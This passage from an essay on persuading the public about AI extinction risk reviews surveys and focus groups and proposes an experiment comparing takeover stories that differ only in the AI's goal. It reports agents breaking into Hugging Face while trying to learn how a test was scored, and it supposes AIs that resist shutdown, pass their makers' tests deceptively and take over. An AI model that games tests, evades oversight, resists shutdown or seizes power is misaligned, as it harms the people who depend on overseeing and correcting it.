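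The response was more favorable at a longer event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a discussion and questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose for 29 people, fell for 6 and stayed the same for 54. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by only one.

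Newcomers changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been readier to engage with the objections Greg Kestin raised as moderator, such as that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human goals better. It is unclear whether the newcomers followed this objection about goals, but they became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The survey can't show whether this was because they understood the subject better or because they had just spent an hour with a confident speaker.

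The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Their average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in a 2023 survey. There was no control group, the speaker helped write the report, and people may have felt pressure to agree with him. The event shows that the case can change willing listeners' views within an evening, but not which part of it did so.

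The focus groups in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, had no such enthusiasm at first. In July 2026 the firm tried to interest conservatives and liberals in catastrophic risk by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August it replaced the quotations with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

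This looks like a large change in both belief and worry. But the firm rewrote other parts of its script between the two rounds and publishes no figures, so the break-in may not explain the whole change. It is also unclear what participants thought the agents wanted. The firm's summary of the account describes the agents escaping, hacking and deceiving, but omits the investigators' finding that they were mainly trying to work out how a test was scored. Participants responded by mentioning *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had already mentioned Hollywood, so the comparison was not entirely their own idea. Still, someone could have left believing in the danger and worried about it while picturing a machine that wanted to be free.

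### An experiment that changes only the goal

No published experiment seems to have tested how an alien goal affects readers, which would require giving them the same story with different goals and comparing the results. Even very large studies have examined other questions. For example, Neuroscience News reports three experiments with 10,800 participants that tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today.

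The closest design is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which used two versions of the same articles. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-like wording made little or no difference to what people thought about AI. A separate group had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and of safety testing after reading articles about catastrophic risks. It was unclear whether they also became more afraid of humans losing control, but there were signs that they described a chatbot in more human terms than before.

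Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. An AI's goal is part of a story's substance, so their result doesn't predict what changing the goal would do. They also excluded anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test, which is sensible for studying how a text affects people who took it in. A test of paperclip stories would need to keep readers who misunderstand, because their misunderstanding is part of the result, and exclude only those who can't recall basic facts, such as where the story takes place.

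Four groups could each read a version of a story about an AI that runs a factory, gradually gains power and takes over. The AI would want paperclips in the first version and its freedom in the second. In the third, its goal would be almost right, like CelestAI's, and in the fourth, readers would never learn the goal, as in Sable's story. The plot and length would stay the same. Half of each group would also read a short scene in which the makers ask for something sensible and the AI passes all their tests.

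Afterward everyone would answer the same questions, with separate ones for each outcome.

| Outcome | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Understanding | An AI wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Its owners plan to switch it off. Why might it resist? |
| Understanding | Would clearer instructions have prevented what happened in the story? |
| Belief | How likely is it that a company will train an AI with a dangerous goal nobody intended? |
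| Worry | How concerned are you about AI risk? |

The question about sand would be the most revealing because it is about a machine that nobody in the experiment has read about. A reader who has understood will answer that the AI can't count sand once it is switched off. A reader who says that it fears death or resents its owners has given it a human motive, perhaps taken from the story. The question about instructions would test whether readers can tell an outer alignment failure from an inner one. Readers who weren't given the scene with the makers could also say how they think the AI got its goal. If most of the paperclip group invented a factory owner who gave the order, that would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's complaint about his example.

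The experiment would also need controls, and *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a model from a different field. Participants wrote stories with an AI about how cuts to science funding or an attack on satellites would affect their own lives. The study compared this with reading a ready-made text on the same subject and with writing about something unrelated. Writing the story made both problems feel closer to people's lives by similar amounts, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations more than the ready-made text. Its effect on their policy opinions was 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites, so measuring only one of these outcomes could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. For paperclips, the equivalent controls would be a plain explanation of the orthogonality thesis and a story unrelated to AI.

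To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, each goal would need

16 ÷ 0.2² = 400 readers.

A test of four goals with two control groups would need 2,400 people, about two-thirds of the number who took Alexander's first survey. Participants should be members of the public and should answer again after a month, because a silly goal might be easier to remember.

If the koan argument is right, readers of the paperclip version will rate the story as the silliest but do best on the question about sand. They might also be the least likely to believe that a real company would build such a machine, because it seems absurd. In that case, the paperclip story would explain the idea well but be a poor warning. Readers of the freedom version might show the opposite pattern, finding the machine frightening and likely but expecting it to calm down if somebody is kind to it. A small experiment like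 this couldn't show the effect of spending a week reading *Crystal Society* or playing *Universal Paperclips* late into the night, but it would at least show whether changing one word in a story changes what readers think a machine is.
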